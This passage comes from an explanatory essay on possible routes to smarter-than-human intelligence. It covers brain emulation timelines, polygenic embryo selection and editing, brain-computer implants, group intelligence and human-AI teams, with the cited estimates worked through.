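
Suppose that in one run research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 25, and a powerful enough computer becomes affordable in 2061. Scanning is then ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, so hardware is the bottleneck and emulation arrives in 2061.

Sandberg tried three ways of projecting the price of computing. Early versions of the paper used data Nordhaus had collected, and the final version used a data set by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee.

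| Projection of computing power | Runs that never succeed | Median date, if it succeeds | Middle half of dates | Last requirement to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, levelling off | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Nordhaus, levelling off | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential growth | 0% | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Hardware in most runs |

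The version with a median of 2059 is more pessimistic overall than the one with a median of 2064, despite its earlier date. Both medians leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives. The 2059 version uses the Nordhaus data, in which computing power levels off much lower, so many runs that need a powerful computer fail instead of succeeding late. Imagine five runs that succeed in 2045, 2055, 2064, 2080 and 2095, with a median of 2064. If slower hardware turns the last two into failures, the median of the rest falls to 2055. The Nordhaus version also gives a higher chance of success before 2040, at 10% compared with 2.4%.

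When we include the runs that never succeed, the Koh and Magee version gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064, and the Nordhaus version about 25% by 2059. The Nordhaus version has no overall median date because more than half of its runs never succeed. The exponential version predicts emulation so late because it follows the slow long-term trend in computing and misses the faster progress after 2000.

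Sandberg advises readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. His guess about hardware now looks dated. If the LessWrong memo is right about the hardware needed, the chips for one emulation would cost about $600 million at $30,000 each, which is already within the model's range of budgets. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in most runs of the main version, so removing it would bring the dates forward. The dates would then depend mainly on how long the neuroscience takes, which Sandberg doubts anyone can estimate until the problem is better understood. His model also assumes that the problem can be solved.

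If neuroscience is the bottleneck, emulation could arrive suddenly, when computers are already powerful. Eckersley and Sandberg consider that order of events less safe. In many runs where this happens, $1 million could pay for a large number of emulations at once. Hanson's economy could then follow quickly, after decades of little apparent progress in the field.

### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

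Bostrom expected AI to arrive before emulation mainly because a half-finished emulation project would already be useful to AI developers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers must partly understand the brain before they can emulate it. If what they know at some stage isn't powerful, they are still far from finished, and if it is, AI companies will take it and use it, because they need only something that works, not a faithful copy of a person. Participants in a strategy workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit also thought brain-inspired AI was likely to come before emulation, and they tentatively advised against speeding emulation up.

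This argument is weaker than it looks, because emulation requires a different kind of understanding from AI. Someone can know exactly how a transistor behaves without knowing how to write a chess program. Similarly, researchers might learn the rules that each type of neuron follows, apply them to a brain scan and get a working mind, without finding any principle of intelligence that AI developers could use. Defenders can answer that the brain, unlike a box of transistors, is a complete working example of how to put the parts together, and that some of its subsystems are probably simple enough to copy early.

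Neuroscience has a mixed record of contributing to AI. Artificial neural networks took their basic idea from biology, and the networks that first made computers good at recognising images took some of their structure from the visual cortex. But neuroscience contributed little to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or to the discovery that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The memo's central guess is that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress. If so, partial results from brain emulation are unlikely to speed up AI decisively.

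However, AI doesn't seem to need the push. It already does valuable work in mathematics and programming, while emulation researchers are still trying to reproduce a fly's brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that in Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts, none of the highly cited AI authors picked emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI, while 46% of another group did. AI authors may undervalue work outside their field, but developments since the survey have favoured their view.

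AI would probably have to stall short of human level for at least twenty years for emulation to arrive first. The brain-inspired argument is strongest then. If language models stopped improving, companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest would look for new ideas, and a field that was learning how real brains work would be an obvious source.

Faster AI progress wouldn't help emulation arrive first either. Better software could trace neurons and design experiments, but Schons doubts this would shorten the whole process much, because tissue still has to be cut, stained and imaged. An emulation that needed AGI's help would by definition arrive after AGI, and the memo estimates that even with AGI available from the start, a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year.

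Brain emulation could still catch up if governments enforced a ban on more capable AI for decades but allowed brain research to continue. They would then have to decide whether the ban covered a program that borrowed only part of a brain's design.

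## Could genetic enhancement produce smarter humans first?

Genetic enhancement would rely on ordinary embryo growth to build the brain, so nobody would have to understand how that brain works. Scientists would only need to know which genetic variants tend to go with higher intelligence and give a child more of them. American parents can already buy the weakest version, in which a laboratory tests several embryos and the parents choose one. The versions that might produce someone smarter than any living person depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

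### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists look for them by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants. If three variants have estimated effects of +0.10, +0.05 and −0.08 IQ points per copy, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of each of the others gets 0.17 points from them. A real score may include thousands of variants.

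In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple several embryos. The laboratory takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA and works out the scores, and the doctor transfers the highest-scoring embryo first. This can help because each embryo gets a different random half of each parent's genes. Compared with an embryo picked at random, the average benefit is:

expected gain = expected maximum of n standard normal draws × accuracy of the score × genetic spread among siblings

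The first factor depends on the number of embryos, n. For ten embryos it is 1.54, the average value of the largest of ten numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the inherited part of the siblings' IQ, so a score that predicted that part perfectly would have an accuracy of 1.

The spread depends on how heritable IQ is. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of that, and half of the genetic variance occurs among children of the same parents, the genetic variance among siblings is about 56, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. With ten embryos, selecting by a perfect score would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, and selecting by a score with an accuracy of 0.4 would add about 4.6.

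| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain with a perfect score | Gain at accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

The perfect-score figures for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos match a table that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published in 2014. Shulman co-wrote the paper while a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, whereas doubling the score's accuracy always doubles it. So for couples with a handful of embryos, most of the possible improvement would come from a more accurate score.

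### What real scores achieve

In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested the idea on simulated embryos built from real people's genomes. Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of 0.21. Because this correlation is with IQ itself, not just its inherited part, the last factor in the formula becomes 15/√2, or about 10.6. For ten embryos, the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points, and their simulations gave about 3. With five embryos, the usual number from one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points.

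Companies now claim larger gains. According to a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia, the online calculator of Herasight, an American company, shows a gain of about 7 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. For that to be right, Herasight's score would have to explain about 18% of the variation in IQ, four times as much as Karavani and colleagues' score.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in the newsletter The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that selecting embryos for IQ would add little even with an ideal genetic score. In a study of siblings, common genetic variants accounted for 14% of the variation in IQ. Taking that as the ceiling, Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 6 points. For comparison, a person's score typically changes by 8 points between two tests taken a month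 apart.

| Estimate | Assumed score | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Perfect | 11.5 |
| Herasight's calculator | The company's own | About 7 |
| The Infinitesimal | The best possible from common variants | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | Based on published data in 2019 | About 3 |

The figures of 6 and 7 may not conflict, because short tests measure intelligence imprecisely. If repeat results on a test correlate at only 0.6, measurement error hides part of the genetic effect, and a ceiling of 14% for test results becomes 23% for the underlying ability, which would allow a gain of nearly 8 points. Herasight's claim is therefore possible, but only if its genetic score is already close to that limit.

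All these gains are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. With Karavani and colleagues' score, the 95% range for one child's IQ extends about 29 points either side of the prediction. They also looked at real families with an average of ten children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, even though scores predict height much better than IQ.

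Some of the gain is also lost because the best embryos may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, applied real IVF patients' success rates to the polygenic scores available in 2016, the expected gain fell from about 3 IQ points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Siblings and ancestry

Polygenic scores are worse at predicting differences between siblings than between strangers. A genetic variant can be more common in well-educated families without affecting the brain. It still helps predict test results among strangers, because it is correlated with the kind of home someone grew up in. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so the variant wouldn't help the parents choose between them.

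The genetic score for years of education, which is closely related to the one for intelligence, explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, according to Emily Merchant, a historian quoted by UC Davis. The gain is proportional to the square root of these percentages, so a couple who relied on the first figure would overestimate their gain by about 70%.

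Merchant adds that the score explains almost none of the variation among people of colour. Most participants in genetic studies have European ancestors, and most variants in a score are only markers that tend to be inherited together with the variants that affect the trait. The link between the two can be weaker in other populations. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that scores work best in people who resemble the participants in the original study. Wider use would therefore require large new studies in Africa and Asia.

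### What parents can buy

Four companies (Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus) offered polygenic embryo selection in February 2026, according to Live Science (2026). The practice is legal in the United States, as the Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* notes, but many other countries let parents test embryos only to prevent serious disease.

Most customers don't just pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to an interview with Herasight, *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*. The companies also encourage them to consider health. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Genomic Prediction gives each embryo a health score and Herasight gives each a longevity index. Parents who give equal weight to four unrelated traits can expect only half the gain on each that they would get by selecting for it alone. The Carmi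 Lab warns that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism, so parents who select only for IQ may unknowingly raise those risks.

No one has measured the effect of polygenic embryo selection on adult intelligence, because the first child born from it was born in 2020. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the method experimental and notes that most of the data come from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, published in September 2026, advises against routinely using the method on its own to choose embryos.

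### Many generations in a dish

Selection from one batch of embryos soon runs out of variation. Iterated embryo selection would create more by breeding the best embryos with one another in the laboratory. Shulman described the idea in its current form in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. It has four steps:

1. Test a set of embryos and pick those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
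3. Fertilise the eggs to make a new set of embryos.
4. Repeat, and finally transfer an embryo to a mother.

If each round took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years instead of more than a century. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from picking the best of ten in each round at less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. Those limits assume a perfectly accurate score. With an accuracy of 0.4, a gain of 4.6 points a round would add up to 23 points after five rounds and 46 after ten. Even these figures are too high, because each round uses up some of the useful variation and the markers in the score gradually become separated from the variants they stand for.

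The missing technology is step 2. In 2016 a Japanese team bred healthy mice from eggs grown entirely from stem cells, but human eggs are much harder to make. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made 82 human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. Most stopped developing after fertilisation, and the remaining embryos had abnormal chromosomes. No one has announced the birth of a child from lab-grown eggs or sperm. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight considers lab-grown eggs a priority for the field, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*.

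A couple with lab-grown eggs could choose from a hundred embryos instead of five. This would probably be possible well before iterated selection, because it needs only one round of egg-making. The gain would be about 7.5 IQ points at a prediction accuracy of 0.4.

Iterated selection gets harder to do safely with every round. Cells pick up mutations as they grow in a dish, and eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that switch certain genes on or off, which the laboratory would have to reset correctly each time. An embryo could look normal and still grow into a sick adult. The law is also unclear. Bans on editing DNA may not cover iterated selection, which doesn't require editing, but British law, for example, allows fertility clinics to use only eggs and sperm that come from ovaries and testes. Gwern guesses that the first optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, and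 that the resulting children might not be genetically related to the parents who raised them.

### Editing an embryo

Editing could in principle give an embryo variants that neither parent has. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated that, if doctors could change several variants at once, ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. The effect on LDL is so large because a few rare variants affect it very strongly.

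Intelligence is a much worse target, since geneticists know of no variants that raise it so strongly. Visscher and colleagues note that a typical variant linked to a complex trait shifts it by less than about 1% of a standard deviation per copy, or less than about 0.15 IQ points. Even at 0.15 points each, adding one copy of each of 100 variants would raise IQ by only 15 points, and a gain of 100 points would take almost 700 edits.

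Even a 15-point gain depends on all 100 variants being causal. Selection can use markers, because the causal variant is usually inherited along with the marker, but editing a marker has no effect. Very few causal variants are known with certainty, even for common diseases. In Visscher and colleagues' model of heart disease, ten correct edits reduce the risk 32-fold, but if the two most important targets are wrong, the reduction is only 9.5-fold.

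Today's tools also can't make hundreds of precise changes safely. If each edit had a 1% chance of damaging DNA somewhere else, 100 edits would cause damage in 63% of embryos. Even a correct edit can do harm, because most variants affect several traits. A variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. Natural selection tends to keep variants with large effects rare, which suggests that large changes are usually bad for health. Visscher and colleagues think it may become technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of causal variants for common diseases in about 30 years, but they call the safety and usefulness of such editing highly uncertain.

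Investors are already funding embryo editing. Preventive, a Californian company, has raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin tests gene editors on cells from donated embryos that carry mutations for inherited diseases. This work is far from editing a hundred variants for intelligence, and Tie says she is interested only in healthy children.

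Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doesn't believe such companies, and told NPR that their real business is improving babies. At least some people in the field do want that. Undark describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley of about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents, whose topics included how to engineer smarter people.

In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments in which people would use edited embryos to have children. In China, He Jiankui went to prison for three years after announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018. The law professor R. Alta Charo fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules, so national bans may only move the first attempts elsewhere.

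### Editing an adult

Some enthusiasts hope to edit genes in adults' brains, which would avoid both the ban on edited babies and the wait for them to grow up. Doctors already edit adult cells. In a sickle cell treatment approved by British and American regulators, they remove blood-forming cells, edit them in a laboratory and put them back.

No existing method comes close to editing an adult's brain in the way that raising intelligence would require. The gene editor would have to reach billions of neurons inside the skull and make the same hundred or more changes in a large share of them, without provoking the immune system or damaging other genes. Even a perfect edit might come too late, because many variants that influence intelligence probably act while the brain is forming. Visscher and colleagues say it is unknown whether editing in adults will ever work for traits with so many variants,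 particularly in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

Adult gene therapy is legal with a regulator's approval, and volunteers can consent for themselves. But regulators weigh risks against benefits, and a chance of serious harm that might be reasonable for a patient with a fatal brain disease would be much harder to justify for a healthy person who wants to be smarter.

### Objections and replies

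Many people object to genetic enhancement whether or not it works. The most common worry is inequality, since rich families would buy it first and pass the advantages on. In Visscher and colleagues' model of disease, inequality in health rises as the first families edit their embryos, and falls below its starting level only after more than half the population has edited genomes. Visscher's team replies that governments could pay for the treatment and offer it first to those who are worst off.

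Others fear a return of eugenics, the movement that led to forced sterilisation in several countries and mass murder in Nazi Germany. Defenders of enhancement answer that those crimes were coercive, whereas a clinic could give parents neutral advice and leave the choice to them. That answer is weaker if countries compete, because, as Visscher and colleagues point out, governments might feel pressure to allow enhancement so as not to fall behind.

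Future children can't consent to the risks of genetic enhancement. Supporters reply that nobody consents to the genes they get by chance, and that natural reproduction also creates new combinations of genes. One proposed safeguard is to allow only combinations that already occur in living people. That seems sensible for health, but it would rule out anyone smarter than the smartest people alive.

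Between 13% and 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence in three surveys cited on the EA Forum, but opinion may change. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with attitudes to IVF, which were similarly negative before the first IVF baby in 1978 and improved greatly afterwards. Attitudes also vary between countries. In one international survey cited by Visscher and colleagues, 64% of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed.

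### Twenty-five years to grow up

Even if all these problems were solved tomorrow, the results would take decades. A child conceived in 2030 would be born in 2030 or 2031, finish school in the late 2040s and start doing original research around 2055. A prodigy might start five years earlier.

With the stronger methods, the wait for children to grow up would start later. If clinics had safe lab-grown eggs by 2035 and then carried out five rounds of selection, the first children would begin research in the early 2060s. If multiple editing arrives in the mid-2050s, as Visscher and colleagues think possible, the first children born from it would begin research around 2080. Schons's central estimate for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s, earlier than any of these dates for starting research.

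The delay also weakens any intelligence explosion. Enhanced geneticists could design a better method, but their successors would need another 25 years to grow up, while software developers can test a new version of an AI model within weeks. Twenty-five years ago, in 2001, computers could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. Only editing adults' genes would avoid the delay, and that is the least developed method.

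### Smarter than human, or more very clever people?

Selecting from ten embryos would not come close to producing smarter-than-human intelligence. A gain of 7 IQ points moves an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

Five rounds of iterated selection with a perfect score would take an average embryo to an IQ of at most 165. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 135,000 already scores that high, or about 60,000 people alive today. The smartest of eight billion people would be at about 196. Using very able donors would help less than their IQs suggest, because exceptional IQs partly reflect luck and upbringing. If genes account for half the variation, the children of two people with IQs of 145 will average about 122.

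Ten rounds could in theory raise IQ by up to 130 points, from 100 to 230. On paper that is higher than the best human, but nobody knows what such a score would mean or whether a brain so far outside the normal range would be healthy. Someone with a better mind than any living chemist, lawyer or programmer would also need years of training to beat the best of them at each job, and would have only one working life to do it in. So even in the most optimistic case, genetic enhancement might produce the greatest physicist in history but not someone who outperforms the best humans at most cognitive work.

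A larger number of exceptional people is a more realistic outcome. The size of the increase would depend on how many parents take part and how much their children gain. If every child gained 7 IQ points, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. If only one child in a hundred did, the number would rise by about 3%. But if a stronger method gave one child in a hundred 30 extra points, the number would slightly more than double.

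Suppose this doubled the world's effective research effort, a generous assumption since research also needs money and equipment. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States imply that a doubling would make up for about 13 years of ideas getting harder to find. That could mean a great many new medicines and inventions, but the change would be much smaller than the industrial revolution. The effect would be larger if the new scientists made discoveries that no number of ordinary scientists could make, or if they came of age in a world that had halted AI and still needed human researchers.

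## Could brain implants or organised groups count as smarter than human?

Brain implants and better organisation work on adults, so they avoid the wait of about 25 years for enhanced children to grow up. Vinge counted interfaces and networks among his ways to superhuman intelligence. Dozens of paralysed people already control computers through implants, and large organisations have long done work that no individual could do.

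### What an implant reads and writes

A brain-computer interface can record signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both. The best-known recording device comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon opens the patient's skull and a robot sews very fine threads into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons. When the patient tries to move a hand, software recognises the pattern of signals and moves a cursor.

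The implant has more than 1,000 electrodes, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. That is about one for every 80 million neurons in the brain. The implant works because neurons in the same region tend to act together. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) compares a region to a choir, in which listening to 1% of the singers gives a good idea of the music. But electrodes in the motor cortex record signals for moving the hand, and they pick up little about how someone solves a physics problem.

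Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to *Neuralink*, Tesla Mag's French summary of the company's announcements. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that by November the company had more than 30, and that American regulators had let it start a larger trial in people with ALS, a paralysing disease. No regulator has yet approved the implant for sale.

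Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it, because engineers have to know which pattern of activity produces the effect they want. Stanford University considers its artificial retina the most mature device that both reads and writes. The device is meant to turn video into pulses that stimulate the cells carrying signals from the eye to the brain. Scientists know fairly well what a healthy retina does with an image, so they know what the device should write, but nobody knows what pattern would make someone understand a theorem.

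Nearly all this work restores something that illness or injury took away. A paralysed woman who can type again has regained an ability most people have, but she isn't more intelligent than before. The closest thing to enhancement is a memory experiment that Robert Hampson and colleagues published in 2018. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, while epilepsy patients were remembering things correctly. Later they stimulated the region with similar patterns, and memory scores rose by about 35%. The experiment had only a handful of patients, though, and because epilepsy often damages memory, the stimulation may also have been restoring a lost ability.

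### Is the slow part the link or the brain?

Musk wants healthy people to have implants too, so that they can keep up with AI. He has said that "we have a bandwidth problem", meaning that fingers are too slow to get thoughts into a computer.

Bostrom thinks the bottleneck is the brain's ability to understand data, since the eye already sends it millions of bits a second, far more than anyone can make sense of. If a cable delivered an encyclopedia straight to the cortex, the brain would still have to do all the work of understanding it. Sending thoughts from one brain to another would be no easier, because each brain stores its concepts in its own way. He concludes that a screen and keyboard provide most of the benefit of an implant without the surgery.

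*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the bottleneck in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

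Finger speed doesn't seem to limit how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
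| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so people act on only a tiny fraction of what they see. The figure of 10 bits a second is very approximate. Estimates for spoken language range from 13 to 39, depending on how much one allows for its predictability. But an old telephone line could easily carry even 50 bits a second.

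An implant can therefore help a patient greatly while doing little for anyone else. The fastest typists among Neuralink's users reach 40 words a minute, about 3 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method. Some users control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second by the company's own measure, about as well as a healthy person with a mouse.

Suppose a novelist writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day and types 40 words a minute. She spends 25 minutes typing, so a brain implant that transmitted each sentence instantly would save her about 5% of the day. It would also let her look things up faster. Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, so at 10 bits a second she could request any of a million facts in about two seconds. She would still have to know what to ask and what to do with the answer.

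Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimate is based on what people do with their bodies, which leaves open whether they think faster than they act. Zheng and Meister think people overestimate how much goes on in their minds because they could think any of a thousand things in the next second, even though they think them one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

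Bits per second are also a poor measure of intelligence, since a great physicist may type no faster than a student. So the estimate is good evidence against large gains from a faster link, but little evidence about a device that did some of the reasoning inside the brain. The obstacle to building such a device is that nobody knows how the brain reasons.

### What the companies reply

Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts that behaviour is slow. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera. A licence plate contains only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read it. An implant may likewise need to record a lot of brain activity to find the few bits that matter. He adds that people want to see their children's faces and move their own arms, and that a spoken description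 or a helpful robot is a poor substitute. Both points are convincing reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither implies that implants would make healthy people smarter.

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, has larger ambitions. It raised about $252 million in its first funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Its founders told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that they would start by combining ultrasound with proteins that strengthen neurons' signals, so that nothing has to penetrate brain tissue. OpenAI argues in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that AI could work out what a user intends even from limited and noisy signals.

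This suggests the best case for a wider link is that it could pick up things people never deliberately express. An AI tutor might detect confusion as it starts and explain the step again. A research assistant might detect which of fifty ideas had caught an expert's interest before she could say why. Jiang agrees that such signals are useful for prediction, but a word that is active in someone's brain may be one she is about to reject. She can either confirm each guess, which slows the exchange to the speed of her decisions, or let the AI make more of the decisions itself.

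### Adding brain tissue

A few researchers want to add neurons to the brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a patent, granted in November, for a layer of lab-grown neurons that sits on the cortex and sends fibres down into it. A camera reads the layer's activity and a light stimulates it. In the patent's experiments, eleven mice as a group learned to control a sound with the added neurons. Sending signals into the brain was less reliable, with only three of seven mice learning to respond.

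Science Corporation, founded by two of the inventors named on the patent, hopes to test a similar device in a person within 16 months. In mice, its version held about 90,000 neurons, roughly half of which were still there after three weeks. Adding 1% to the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex would take 160 million, nearly 1,800 times as many as the device held. Both companies use the cells as a gentler alternative to wires, so neither experiment tested whether extra neurons improve thinking. Some evidence for that idea comes from a 2013 study in which young mice given human glial cells, which support neurons, grew up to learn faster than ordinary mice. No one knows whether adding human cells would have a similar effect on a human brain, which already has them.

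*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares implants with brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In this model, a machine can add any amount of computing power, but a person can understand and approve only as much as the brain can process. Organoids would raise that limit because they would become part of the brain, though a large one might change who the person is. The model contains no data, and the claim that added tissue adds capacity is an assumption.

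### Groups that outperform their members

No individual could design an airliner or measure the mass of the Higgs boson. A 2015 paper reporting a measurement of that mass has 5,154 authors. Markets are also hard to beat. Over fifteen years, roughly nine in ten professionally managed funds that invest in large American companies do worse than the market index, partly because of their fees.

If a group only had to beat the best individual at most cognitive work, a large university might already qualify. Smarter-than-human intelligence would then have arrived centuries ago, and the industrial revolution could be one of its effects. That might support the claim that such intelligence transforms the world, but it would make the idea useless for predicting anything new. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence avoids this by requiring a group to far outperform existing organisations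 as well as existing minds, which no group does yet.

Some groups do well simply because individual errors cancel out. If n people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 1, and the correlation between their errors is r, the typical error of their average is:

√(r + (1 − r)/n)

When people's errors are independent, averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the people read the same newspapers, averaging 100 estimates reduces it only to 0.456 of one person's error, and averaging a million only to 0.447. Beyond a modest size, a crowd therefore improves much more by becoming more varied than by adding people.

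Averaging doesn't help much when a problem needs one very good idea. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played chess against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and then voted. Strong young players advised them, and the game was difficult, but Kasparov won.

### Is there such a thing as group intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. One factor explained just over 40% of the variation in the groups' results, and it was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

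If that is right, an organisation could become much smarter without recruiting smarter people. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, in three studies with 312 people published in 2017, found that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and that equal turn-taking made no difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor.

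Woolley and her collaborators replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Their dataset is much larger, but they have a stake in the answer. Even if they are right, the factor only ranks small groups against one another on short tasks, so it doesn't show how far any group could surpass the best human.

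### The cost of talking

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people have 45 pairs and 100 people have 4,950. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and needs half an hour a week with each colleague to stay coordinated. The hours left for actual work are:

n × (40 − 0.5(n − 1))

If each member of a group works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that meeting with each other member, the group's remaining work time peaks at 820 hours a week, with 40 or 41 people. That is about what 20 people could do if they never had to talk. With 81 people, meetings would take up everyone's working hours.

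Real organisations avoid this by dividing work into parts and having most people talk only to their own team and manager, but this loses information. If each layer of management passes on 90% of what matters, six layers pass on only 53%. Better tools reduce the loss, and programmers who have never met now build large systems together. But each member must still read or listen to other people's ideas, taking in a few dozen bits a second. Many copies of one AI model could share what they learn far faster.

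History also gives little reason to expect a sudden jump. Bloom and colleagues measured an enormous growth in research effort, which kept progress going but didn't produce anything like an intelligence explosion. A group of people could still become a collective superintelligence, but it would probably need a way around the slowness of language, and AI is the most likely source of help.

### Do people and AI work better together?

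A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Combining people with AI improved on people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

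A person can make a good AI's results worse by overruling it when it is right. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a person overrules it 15 times, correcting five mistakes but spoiling ten correct answers. Together they get 85. To improve on the AI, the person has to recognise when it is wrong, but doesn't have to be better at the task overall.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's AI systems. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. Doctors would presumably have done better, and the models were from 2024, but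 the trial shows that a person and a model together can do much worse than the model alone when they communicate poorly.

People still contribute a lot to work that AI can't yet do reliably, such as the longer research tasks at OpenAI. Teams of people and AI may therefore be the first systems to beat the best humans at most cognitive work. This would happen while people and AI can still correct each other, as they could in the early years of superhuman chess programs.

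### Which route gets the credit?

If such a team came first, it could count as an organised group, because it consists of people and tools working together, or as AI, because it would not have got there without AI. The same question applies on a small scale to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since perhaps neither the mathematician nor Claude would have succeeded alone.

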